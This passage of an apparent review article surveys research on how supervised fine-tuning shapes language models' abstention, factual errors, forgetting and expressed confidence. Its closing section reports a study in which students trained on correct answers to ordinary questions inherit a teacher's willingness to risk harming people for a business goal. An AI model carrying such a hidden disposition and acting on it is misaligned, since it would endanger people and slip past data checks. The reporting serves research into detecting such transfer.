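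Luo and colleagues took the 1,600 examples with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest, each group making up 2.5% of the data. In one high-scoring example, the user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the answer is a refusal because she is fictional. In a low-scoring one, the user asks whether Aquaria's "Luxaeterna" and "Shambala" are similar music "or not something you know". Although the user has offered the option of not knowing, the answer is that the two are distinct but can share atmospheric and thematic similarities. A model that has not seen either title learns from this example to produce a comparison anyway.

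The researchers then retrained each model with one set of examples altered. Deleting examples or doubling their weight had small and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the answers while keeping the questions worked much better. Answers that expressed inability to answer raised abstention in all four models, and answers that expressed compliance lowered it. The table shows how often each model abstained on questions that called for abstention, with the share of its abstentions that were appropriate in brackets.

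| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten to abstain | High-scoring examples rewritten to abstain | Low-scoring examples rewritten to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% (66%) | 39% (66%) | 43% (63%) | 49% (62%) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% (75%) | 48% (67%) | 56% (69%) | 63% (64%) |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% (73%) | 47% (72%) | 63% (66%) | 49% (72%) |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% (77%) | 50% (73%) | 60% (71%) | 63% (68%) |

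In three of the four models, the largest gain came from rewriting the low-scoring examples, the group that includes the answer about "Luxaeterna".

Kang and colleagues' hypothesis may explain why rewriting does so much more than deletion. Suppose that 10,000 of the 64,000 examples are unfamiliar and 1,000 of those already abstain, so that the model's default is to abstain 10% of the time. Deleting 1,600 of the confident answers leaves 7,400 others in place and raises the share of abstentions only to 1,000 in 8,400, or 12%. Doubling the weight of those 1,600 answers lowers the share to just under 9%. Rewriting them as abstentions raises it to 2,600 in 10,000, or 26%. Rewriting 1,600 examples chosen at random from the whole mixture would change only about 225 of the confident answers to unfamiliar questions, for a share of 12%. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the order of the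 results.

The models also abstained more often when they should have answered. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the low-scoring examples, OLMo2-7B's rate of appropriate abstention rose from 47% to 63%, but its overall share of correct decisions about whether to answer stayed at 70% because the extra needless abstentions offset the extra appropriate ones.

These experiments also don't directly test the claim about unfamiliar facts. The questions that defined the target behaviour mostly either had answers nobody can know, such as how long it will be before AI takes over the world, or rested on a false premise. A model could learn to recognize such questions from their wording, without any information about its own knowledge. A ranking computed on OLMo2-1B also picked out useful examples for the other three models, as one would expect if the examples matter mainly because of the questions and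 much less because of what each model knows. The rewrites meant to reduce abstention were stock phrases such as "I am fully ready to comply with your request". They could lower abstention by teaching the model an empty formula rather than teaching it to assert facts it doesn't know.

### Signals of familiarity inside the model

Training can teach a model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions only if something in the model distinguishes them from familiar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's internal activations at any moment as a combination of a few directions from a large set.

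The researchers first asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They then searched for directions that were active on the last token of known names and inactive on unknown ones, or the reverse. The best directions worked for all four kinds of item and lay in the middle layers. The "unknown" direction is active on "Wilson Brown", an invented player, and on slightly altered famous names, such as "Michael Joordan" and the film *20 Angry Men*.

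To test whether these directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed them in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asked it 100 questions about unknown items. The model abstained almost every time when they strengthened the "unknown" direction, and far less than usual when they removed that direction from its weights. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced abstention only slightly, but it did make the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

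The most important detail for SFT is that Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the base model, before any demonstration had taught it to abstain, and that the same directions controlled abstention in the chat model. Google's developers had included examples of abstention in Gemma 2's fine-tuning data. The most likely explanation is that the base model already had a signal for unfamiliar names and fine-tuning connected "I don't know" to it. This would also explain how a model can learn so much from which questions had abstention labels in the trivia experiment.

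The same signal affects recall. Some of the model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, carry facts from a name to the point where the answer begins. These heads attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Strengthening the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to a famous name.

A model's statements about what it knows don't match the signal well. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an item, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown items. Strengthening the "unknown" direction on known items made "yes" less likely, but strengthening the "known" direction on unknown items had only a slight effect.

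### Recognizing a name without knowing the answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, seems to abstain by default. Features that promote a "can't answer" response become active whenever the prompt is formatted as a conversation with the assistant. Features for known people and topics then suppress them. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologizes and says it has no record of such a person. When the question is about Michael Jordan, the known-name features suppress the apology and the model answers "Basketball". If the prompt is plain prose to continue, with no assistant in it, the model says that Batkin plays pickleball.

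This arrangement is close to what the blind-guess hypothesis predicts for a model trained mostly to abstain on unfamiliar questions. Interventions partly support it. Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question makes the model name a sport more or less at random, but strengthening the unknown-name features alone on the Jordan question does not make it abstain. Most of the effects also require changes much larger than the features' normal range, so the circuit identified so far is probably only part of the mechanism.

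When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gives the title of a famous paper he did not write. His name is familiar enough to weaken the "can't answer" features, even though the model can't retrieve a paper he wrote. Suppressing the known-name features eventually makes the model abstain again. Kang and colleagues left open cases like this one, in which a familiar person is paired with an unfamiliar fact. Demonstrations can teach a model to abstain when a certain signal is present, but if that signal depends on whether a name is familiar, the model will still answer many questions about famous people that it should decline.

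Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal closer to the answer. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, they compared activations just before right and wrong answers, leaving out questions on which the model abstained. The best direction in those activations had an AUROC of 0.73, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer scored as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In ordinary text, this direction responds to phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It helps predict errors, but is much too weak to prevent most of them.

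The "I don't know" features can also respond to the role a model is given, not only to what it knows. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes a preliminary case study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku is told "You are a preschool student" and then asked for the square root of 27. It replies that it doesn't know and suggests playing with blocks. Without the instruction, or when told it is a graduate student, it correctly answers 3√3. The child's role makes the "I don't know" features more active, and a feature for problems without an easy solution adds to the effect. That second feature is inactive when the question is the square root of 25, and the model then answers even as a preschool student. Its abstention on the square root of 27 fits what a preschooler would know, just as the original demonstrators' abstentions fit what they themselves knew.

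### When the signal does not stop the answer

A model can have information that a question is unanswerable and still answer it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the questions have no definite answer, and others come with a passage or set of documents that lacks the necessary information.

They measured the model's leaning before it writes anything:

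$$\Delta(x) = z_{c}(x) - z_{a}(x)$$

Here *z*_a is the highest raw score among tokens that typically begin an abstention, and *z*_c is the highest among all other tokens. A positive value means the model leans towards answering. The sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases. The value also separated answerable from unanswerable questions reasonably well, with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

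Each attention head and each feed-forward block adds its output to a running total from which the model computes these scores, so researchers can measure how much each component contributes to the leaning. To find which components matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions. In the median model, about 5% of components kept a definite role despite pressure to open or close all the gates. Components that favour answering tend to be in earlier layers, and those that favour abstention in later ones. On average, the leaning towards answering builds up through the first 80% of the layers whether or not the model ends up abstaining. It then drops sharply when the model successfully abstains, but when the model gives an unsupported answer, the leaning keeps rising until about 90% of the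 way through and falls too late to prevent the answer.

Amplifying the two groups of components moved the errors in opposite directions.

| Intervention | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Answer-favouring components amplified up to threefold | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-favouring components amplified up to threefold | 41.5% | 19.7% |

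When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the answer-favouring components tenfold, the models nearly stopped abstaining needlessly. But even when they amplified the abstention-favouring components a thousandfold, the models still answered a considerable share of unanswerable questions. They conclude that the late correction is too weak to reliably reverse the earlier build-up.

Removing the abstention-favouring components made the models answer more, as expected, with 17.1% of decisions flipping from abstaining to answering and 7.8% flipping the other way. But removing the answer-favouring components also made the models answer more, with 31.7% of decisions flipping towards answering and only 3.4% towards abstaining. It also reduced the AUROC by 0.17, compared with 0.03 for removing the abstention-favouring components. This is probably because of how the gates sort components. A component counts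 as favouring answers if it pushes towards answering more strongly on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, so removing it destroys some of the information about which questions are answerable. The picture of an early accelerator and a late brake is therefore too simple, at least for the early components.

The models also make poor use of the information they have. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the contributions of these components and used it to decide whether to abstain. It was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of Δ, and it reduced needless abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%. Better training could in principle close some of that gap without giving the model any new facts.

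It is still unclear how much demonstrations contribute to the gap. Nguyen and colleagues examined only fully post-trained models, so the early push towards answering could come from pretraining, confident SFT answers or later rewards. Their questions were also unanswerable for any reader, not just for a particular model.

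## Whether the errors come from a habit of answering or from damaged knowledge

A model that makes more factual errors after SFT may have picked up a habit of answering when it doesn't know, or the training may have damaged its knowledge of facts it used to recall. In the second explanation, storing a new fact changes weights that also hold old ones. After learning that some obscure town is in Greece, for example, the model may start to put Milan there too. The two problems need different remedies, because "I don't know" examples might break the habit but wouldn't restore a lost fact, and protecting stored facts wouldn't help with questions the model could never answer.

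Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found signs of both problems in small models trained on invented biographies. As soon as the models learned facts about particular people, they made overconfident predictions about people they had never seen. Further training on new people quickly corrupted the stored facts.

### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

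To detect damage, researchers have to know what the model could answer before fine-tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, short factual questions. They asked each question with ten different sets of four solved examples, and each time recorded the model's top answer and 16 randomly sampled answers.

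| Category | Top answer | Random samples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers, varying the share of Unknown ones. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes the model had learned everything, and the Unknown examples had become harmful.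 A simple regression fits the results well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,K - 8.3\,U$$

*K* and *U* are the known and Unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. The damage extended even to facts the model had known well. A model trained only on Unknown examples answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at its best stopping point, but 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data.

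This timing counts against a simple habit explanation. By the best stopping point, the model had been trained to answer thousands of questions outside its knowledge, several times each, yet it still recalled almost all the secure facts. The errors came later, as it learned the new answers.

Gekhman and colleagues nevertheless leaned towards habit, because the harm spread to kinds of question that were absent from training. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are located made the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points on such questions and by up to 14 on the kinds used in training. But damaged knowledge could produce the same pattern if new facts disturb something that all the old ones depend on. The researchers counted any wrong answer to a previously known question as a hallucination, and did not try to separate facts the model had forgotten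 from facts it still stored but failed to produce.

### Relabelling the unknown examples

In another test, they replaced the answers to the Unknown examples with "I don't know". Unknown examples made up half of the training set. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

| Labels on Unknown examples | Training | Questions answered | Accuracy on those | Right answers per 100 questions |
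|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Best stopping point | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0 |
| Correct answers | 50 passes | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8 |
| "I don't know" | Best stopping point | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3 |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4 |

Longer training lowered the model's accuracy by 4.2 points with the original labels, but with the new labels, accuracy on the questions it answered did not change. At the best stopping point, relabelling prevented about 35 wrong answers per hundred questions but also about seven right ones, a trade-off many users would accept.

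However, this result does not distinguish between the two explanations. Relabelling teaches the model to abstain and also removes the new facts from the training data, so both explanations predict an improvement. Although the figure stayed at 61.8%, the number of right answers fell by about two per hundred.

### A million new facts without much forgetting

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, investigated why fine-tuned models lose answers they knew. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown questions and tested it on other HighlyKnown questions. Test accuracy reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they left out the Unknown examples, accuracy stayed near 96%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters ended 11 to 12 points below copies trained without new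 facts.

They considered three explanations. They reasoned that if SFT teaches a general habit of answering regardless of knowledge, the losses should be similar whatever the new facts are about. If the model is running out of storage capacity, losses should grow with the number of new facts. If new facts interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations, losses should depend on how similar those representations are.

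To separate these explanations, researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned every new fact in both conditions. With a million realistic names, its score on previously known real places fell 39 points. With random identifiers, it fell between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Replacing the countries with invented names or random labels made little difference, so the effect came from the place names.

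The researchers also made intermediate names by swapping one or two pieces of a realistic name for random ones. They trained on 10,000 facts of each type. Before training, they measured similarity as the cosine between the base model's representations of the invented places and of real cities.

| Name of the invented place | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known places |
|---|---|---|
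| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence for interference and against a simple capacity limit. It's less clear what kind of similarity matters. Kaplan and colleagues call it semantic, but their realistic names also share spelling with real ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied the wording and meaning of reasoning tasks separately. After a model learned new facts through one task, performance dropped by 17% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words.

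### Why similar facts interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as an associative memory, a table of weights that pairs each subject with its answer. The score of an answer *y* for a subject *x* is

$$s_y(x) = u_y^{\top} W k_x$$

where *k*ₓ is the model's internal representation of the subject (its "key"), *u*_y is the direction in the output that favours the answer, and *W* holds the stored pairs. The model returns the answer with the highest score.

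Learning a new fact, with subject *x*ⱼ and answer *a*ⱼ, adds a term to *W*. That term also changes the scores for an old subject *x*ₕ:

$$\delta_y(x_h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j \rangle \times \langle k_{x_j},\, k_{x_h} \rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate and *ū*ⱼ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The first bracket measures how strongly the update pushes towards answer *y*, and the second measures how similar the two subjects' keys are. The keys for Bergadena and Milan are similar, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece. Learning the same fact about "Loc_fcfb46ee" produces an equally strong push towards Greece but has little effect on Milan.

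Over many new facts, the chance of losing an old one is roughly

$$P(\text{old fact lost}) \approx g(r), \qquad r = \frac{m\,\sqrt{d}}{\eta\,\sqrt{M q}}$$

where *g* is a decreasing function, *m* is the lead of the right answer over its nearest competitor before training, *d* is the number of dimensions, *M* is the number of new facts and *q* is the average squared overlap between their keys and the old fact's key. Halving the overlap protects an old fact as much as cutting the number of new facts to a quarter. The formula also implies that the model should lose shakier facts first, and it did: accuracy fell by about 21 points on MaybeKnown questions, compared with 13 on HighlyKnown ones, measured from before training.

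The derivation assumes that keys stay fixed during training, although Kaplan and colleagues' measurements show that they move. It also assumes that no two new facts share an answer, which is false when the answers for thousands of places come from the same list of countries. Kaplan and colleagues therefore use the formula to predict which conditions cause more forgetting, but not how much.

### Learning new facts while keeping the old ones

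If interference causes the loss, a method that limits it should preserve old facts without preventing the model from learning new ones. Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model serves as the teacher. They trained the model for one pass on known questions, froze a copy, and then trained on the full mixture with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}})$$

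The added term penalizes the student when its output probabilities move away from the frozen copy's. This cut forgetting of known facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model still learned 93% of the new ones, compared with 95% under ordinary SFT. Methods that limit changes to the weights kept at most 83% of the known facts, compared with 91% for self-distillation. Training only the attention layers also protected known facts, but the model then learned just 1% of the new ones.

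This result also helps separate forgetting from habit. The teacher's training data contained only questions with answers, so the added term does not encourage abstention. The student kept its old facts but presumably remained just as likely to answer questions outside its knowledge.

The researchers repeated the comparison on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, and tested recall on 229 known facts. Standard SFT ended 7.4 points below the highest accuracy in any run, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. The direction matches the controlled experiments, but the evidence is weaker because the 7.4 points amount to 17 questions and standard SFT ended only 2.6 points below its starting accuracy.

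### Forgotten or only inaccessible

A model may still know facts that it no longer produces, so "damaged knowledge" may be too strong a term. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose accuracy on old facts fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. The researchers briefly retrained it on half of those facts and tested it on the other half. They concluded that it had kept the facts, because a model that had lost them would have scored near zero on the half left out of the retraining.

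Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, traced much of this kind of collapse to a shift that moves the representations of all old facts in the same direction. In OLMo 2 1B, removing the largest component of fine-tuning's change to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random component of the same size did nothing. A slower erosion of individual facts remained. The common shift could also explain, without assuming a habit of answering, why Gekhman and colleagues saw harm on unrelated kinds of question.

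Dang and colleagues found that models which had learned new facts paid less attention to the person named in the question, another sign of lost access. When examples of known facts made up 20% of the data and came at the end of training, accuracy returned almost to that of a model trained only on known facts. It improved even for kinds of fact the added examples didn't cover.

### Questions the model never knew

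These experiments refute the idea that models lose facts because of a general habit of answering. But Kaplan and colleagues' measure uses only questions that the model used to answer correctly, and a readiness to answer does no harm on those. The argument about copying a better-informed writer and the blind-guess hypothesis both concern questions whose answers the model never knew. The blind-guess hypothesis predicts invented answers to unfamiliar questions, so it doesn't apply to the Milan example. The argument and the hypothesis could both be correct even if interference caused all the forgetting.

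Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, took two chat models that abstained on questions they could not answer and fine-tuned them on new facts. Abstention on such questions fell to zero with all three training sets. It stayed at 95% or more when the researchers updated only some of the weights and penalized changes in the model's output on training questions with invented names swapped in. Models can therefore learn new facts and still abstain. But the penalty directly preserves the original model's responses to unfamiliar names, so it would work whether the errors came from a habit of answering or from interference with existing knowledge. The study also had no comparison model trained only on known facts.

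The ability to recognize unanswerable questions seems to survive fine-tuning too. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to separate answerable from unanswerable questions using a chat model's internal activations. The classifier still worked after fine-tuning had made the model abstain much less. About 60 training steps on "I don't know" examples restored much of the abstention. Shi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning impairs the model's ability to express its ignorance but leaves its awareness of that ignorance intact. The classifier result is better evidence for this than the quick recovery, because a model that had never abstained might also learn to do so in 60 steps.

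A decisive experiment would start with a model that abstains reliably and train copies of it on different data, with an answer to every question. It would then measure abstention on real, obscure places that appear in none of the training sets, alongside accuracy on places the model used to know. The explanations predict different losses of abstention:

| Training examples | Habit of answering everything | Habit of answering unfamiliar questions | Interference from new facts |
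|---|---|---|---|
| Known places | Loss | Little loss | Little loss |
| Random identifiers, fixed countries | Loss | Loss | Little loss |
| Realistic invented names, fixed countries | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Realistic invented names, a new random country each time | Loss | Loss | Little loss |

The last row matters most because the second row can't rule out a habit of answering as the cause of the errors. Even if the model in the second row still abstained on real places, it might have learned to guess only when it sees a random identifier. The last row uses realistic names whose country changes every time, so the model gets the same practice in answering without knowledge but has no stable fact to store.

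## How wording that sounds certain passes from writer to model

A demonstration can give the capital of Mauritania as "It's Nouakchott" or "I think it's Nouakchott". Both versions answer the question and name the right city, so counting errors or abstentions would not distinguish them. They differ only in expressed confidence, which the model learns along with the fact during SFT.

An answer can sound certain without a word like "certainly". In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI agent's reply. The participants chose to rely on openings like "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and on plain statements about as often. When the opening was a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A demonstrator who writes down a fact without hedging therefore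 sounds confident, even without meaning to.

### What developers ask demonstrators to write

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness when they labelled the training data, and reversed that order for the final evaluations. Under the evaluation instructions, a model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail should reject the premise instead of hedging with "It's not totally clear". OpenAI generally told contractors to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for.

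Volunteers wrote the Open Assistant dataset. According to the summary of its guidelines in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), replies should be polite, helpful, concise, friendly and safety-aware. The guidelines also encourage writers to point out weaknesses of automated assistants, such as hallucination. But none of those five qualities covers how to word a half-remembered fact, and a writer trying to be concise may well leave out "I think".

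Databricks employees wrote another early public set, Dolly. Halfway through the project, they got the option of answering one another's questions. According to a copy of the dataset's documentation on DagsHub, they were to choose only questions they could reasonably be expected to answer correctly. This rule makes the answers more accurate, but it removes the cases in which an honest writer would have hedged or abstained. If the writer who knows 95 of 100 answers skips the other five questions, the demonstrations contain no abstentions. If the model that can answer 60 copies those demonstrations, it gives unfounded answers to all 40 of the others, up from 38.

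### How often demonstrations hedge

In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) searched for expressions of certainty and uncertainty in 10,000 examples from each of four public demonstration sets: Tülu 3, Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat. Expressions that strengthen a claim outnumbered those that weaken it in every set except Tülu 3. However, most expressions in every set except Aya were neutral or ambiguous, so the comparison covers only a minority of the expressions in those three sets.

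These counts probably understate how certain the demonstrations sound. A search for marker phrases misses plain statements, which participants in Zhou and colleagues' study trusted as much as explicitly certain ones. Even Tülu 3 could therefore sound confident to most readers. The four sets don't include Open Assistant or Dolly, and the three categories don't separate "I don't know" from other answers, so the counts don't show how often demonstrators abstain.

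Base models have also learned from writers with different hedging habits. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023) reports a search of a popular pretraining dataset's posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Hedges such as "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 436 times per million words in answers and 222 times in questions.

### Hedges that have nothing to do with doubt

A model that imitates text also picks up hedges that the writer used out of politeness or convention. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a 318-million-parameter model trained on Classical Chinese. The model expressed uncertainty in 8.3% of its responses to prompts like its training data and in only 3.5% of its responses to unfamiliar ones, although its predictions were worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The likely reason is that Classical Chinese texts are full of courtesies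 such as "This foolish minister does not know". A small Japanese model trained on Wikipedia expressed no uncertainty in 300 responses. Both results concern small models and pretraining, but SFT uses the same kind of loss.

Social roles affect the wording of much larger models too. People tend to hedge more when they speak to someone of higher status. Ulmer and colleagues gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imagined settings. In a neutral setting, most models expressed confidence either in words or in numbers, or not at all. When playing a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. The questions were the same, so gaps in the models' knowledge can't explain the difference.

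Simply adding hedges to demonstrations could therefore teach a model to sound modest in certain kinds of text. To make hedges informative, developers have to place them where the model itself is unsure. Eikema and colleagues do this by matching each hedge to how much the model's own samples agree.

### Base models and their tuned versions

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. They ran the tuned versions with and without the chat template, the formatting that labels text as the user's or the assistant's. The table shows their results averaged over the six models.

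| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error of answer probabilities | Calibration error of stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 6.2 points | 39.3 points |
| Tuned, no chat template | 71.8% | 19.3 points | 54.8 points |
| Tuned, with chat template | 72.9% | 22.0 points | 60.8 points |

Most of the damage to the answer probabilities appeared even without the chat template, so the chat format is not the main cause. But instruction tuning here includes both SFT and any training stages that followed it, and Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of stages suggests that the later ones caused much of this damage too.

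Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared base and tuned versions of three other models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The calibration of answer probabilities worsened in all nine comparisons, but the calibration of stated confidence improved in six. The studies probably disagree because their questions differed. Proskurina and colleagues asked each model only about the answer it had chosen, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options in turn, three of which are always wrong. A model that gives 90% confidence every time has an error of 65 points in that test, but only 8 points when asked about its own choices if 82% of them are right.

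The average stated confidence of two of the models in Proskurina and colleagues' study shows what changed.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | Stated confidence, base | Stated confidence, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2% | 82.2% | 49.2% | 90.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 64.1% | 68.4% | 48.2% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 70.8% | 75.9% | 46.8% | 91.1% |
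| Mistral-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.1% | 83.4% | 76.6% | 93.8% |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 59.6% | 59.7% | 84.9% | 91.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 57.4% | 69.2% | 47.9% | 92.2% |

After tuning, both models stated an average confidence of 90% to 94% on every benchmark, while their accuracy ranged from 60% to 83%. This seems to be a figure they gave out of habit. The base version of Llama also had a habitual figure, just under 50%, so tuning replaced one number that poorly reflected its accuracy with another. The higher number happened to be closer to the model's accuracy where it was usually right. The stated confidence of the third model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose much less, by 9 to 12 points, and stayed below its accuracy on all three benchmarks.

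### Higher confidence in answers labelled as its own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asked the model how likely it was to be right. On average, the six models gave higher ratings when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The gap was 16 points when the researchers read confidence from token probabilities, 18 when the models stated a percentage and 27 when they chose from phrases such as "somewhat high". For GPT-5.2, the gaps were 8, 11 and 22 points.

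The researchers had inserted all four options in turn, including ones the model would not have chosen, so the higher ratings can't come only from the model's original reasons for choosing an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that models implicitly trust their own outputs. Another possible explanation is that models learn this pattern from demonstrations. In SFT data, the assistant's turn nearly always contains an answer from someone who knew it, while the user's turn contains questions and mistakes. A model could learn that text in the assistant's turn is usually right, much as Ortega and colleagues' imitator learned that the opened box always held the prize. Nobody has tested this explanation on checkpoints with SFT alone. The prompts also differed slightly, using "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

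### When confidence scores move in opposite directions

Supervised fine-tuning can change a model's internal confidence even when the training answers contain no expressions of confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models on translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics, and tracked 12 confidence scores. Some scores use the probabilities of the output tokens, while others measure how closely outputs agree when the model runs several times with random parts of the network switched off.

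They measured how well each score ranked good outputs above bad ones, which is closer to discrimination than to strict calibration. After SFT, this ranking worsened in 112 of 216 combinations of model, task and score, and improved in the other 104. In more detailed tests of one score of each kind, the two tended to err in opposite directions. The average token probability often rose while output quality fell. For Llama 3.1-8B on reading comprehension, this happened on 51% of test items, and the reverse on 12%. The agreement score more often fell while quality rose. Exceptions included Flan-T5 on translation, where the token probability fell on 80% of items.

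The proposed explanation is that SFT concentrates probability on a single target answer for each prompt, which makes outputs that resemble the training data more probable whether or not they are right. A confidence score measured before training may no longer be accurate afterwards, which matters to anyone who uses it to decide where to put hedges.

A model can also use doubtful wording when its internal confidence is high. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) compared the phrases in models' written reasoning with the probability of the final answer in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*. In a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, "maybe" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence, and "double check" with lower confidence. Teaching a model to write "perhaps" therefore does not necessarily make it less certain internally.

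### The missing experiment

There appears to be no published experiment that trains copies of one model on the same answers, worded with different degrees of certainty. It would be simple to run. One copy would be trained on "It is X", another on "I think it is X", and a third on a random mix with half the answers worded each way. Given the training loss, the copies should hedge about 0%, 100% and 50% of their answers to similar new questions, regardless of which facts they have learned. It is harder to predict whether the hedging copy would also produce lower confidence percentages, abstain more often or give more varied answers when sampled.

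Without that test, the evidence is indirect. It supports the claim that a model's wording follows the conventions of its training text. It also shows that tuned models state higher confidence than their base versions, but not how much of the increase comes from assertive demonstrations.

### A disposition carried by correct answers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, provide controlled evidence that a model can pick up its teacher's disposition from correct answers to ordinary questions. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing and one less willing to risk harming people in pursuit of a goal, and had both answer the same science and mathematics questions. They kept only correct answers to questions that every version of the teacher could solve, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They then trained smaller models, some from other families, on these answers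 and tested them on scenarios in which a business goal conflicts with human safety. The table shows how often each model avoided the harmful option.

| Model | Harm-accepting version | Harm-avoiding version |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Qwen3-32B | 25% | 56% |
| Student, Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 59% |
| Student, Granite-4.1-8B | 28% | 52% |

Much of the effect came from the about 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have continued the same text differently, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these tokens out of the loss cut the gap between the two Qwen students from 28 points to 20, and between the two Granite students from 23 to 10. Neither having another model paraphrase the answers nor later preference training removed the effect. With a Mistral teacher, however, the transfer was weaker, and the Granite students barely differed.

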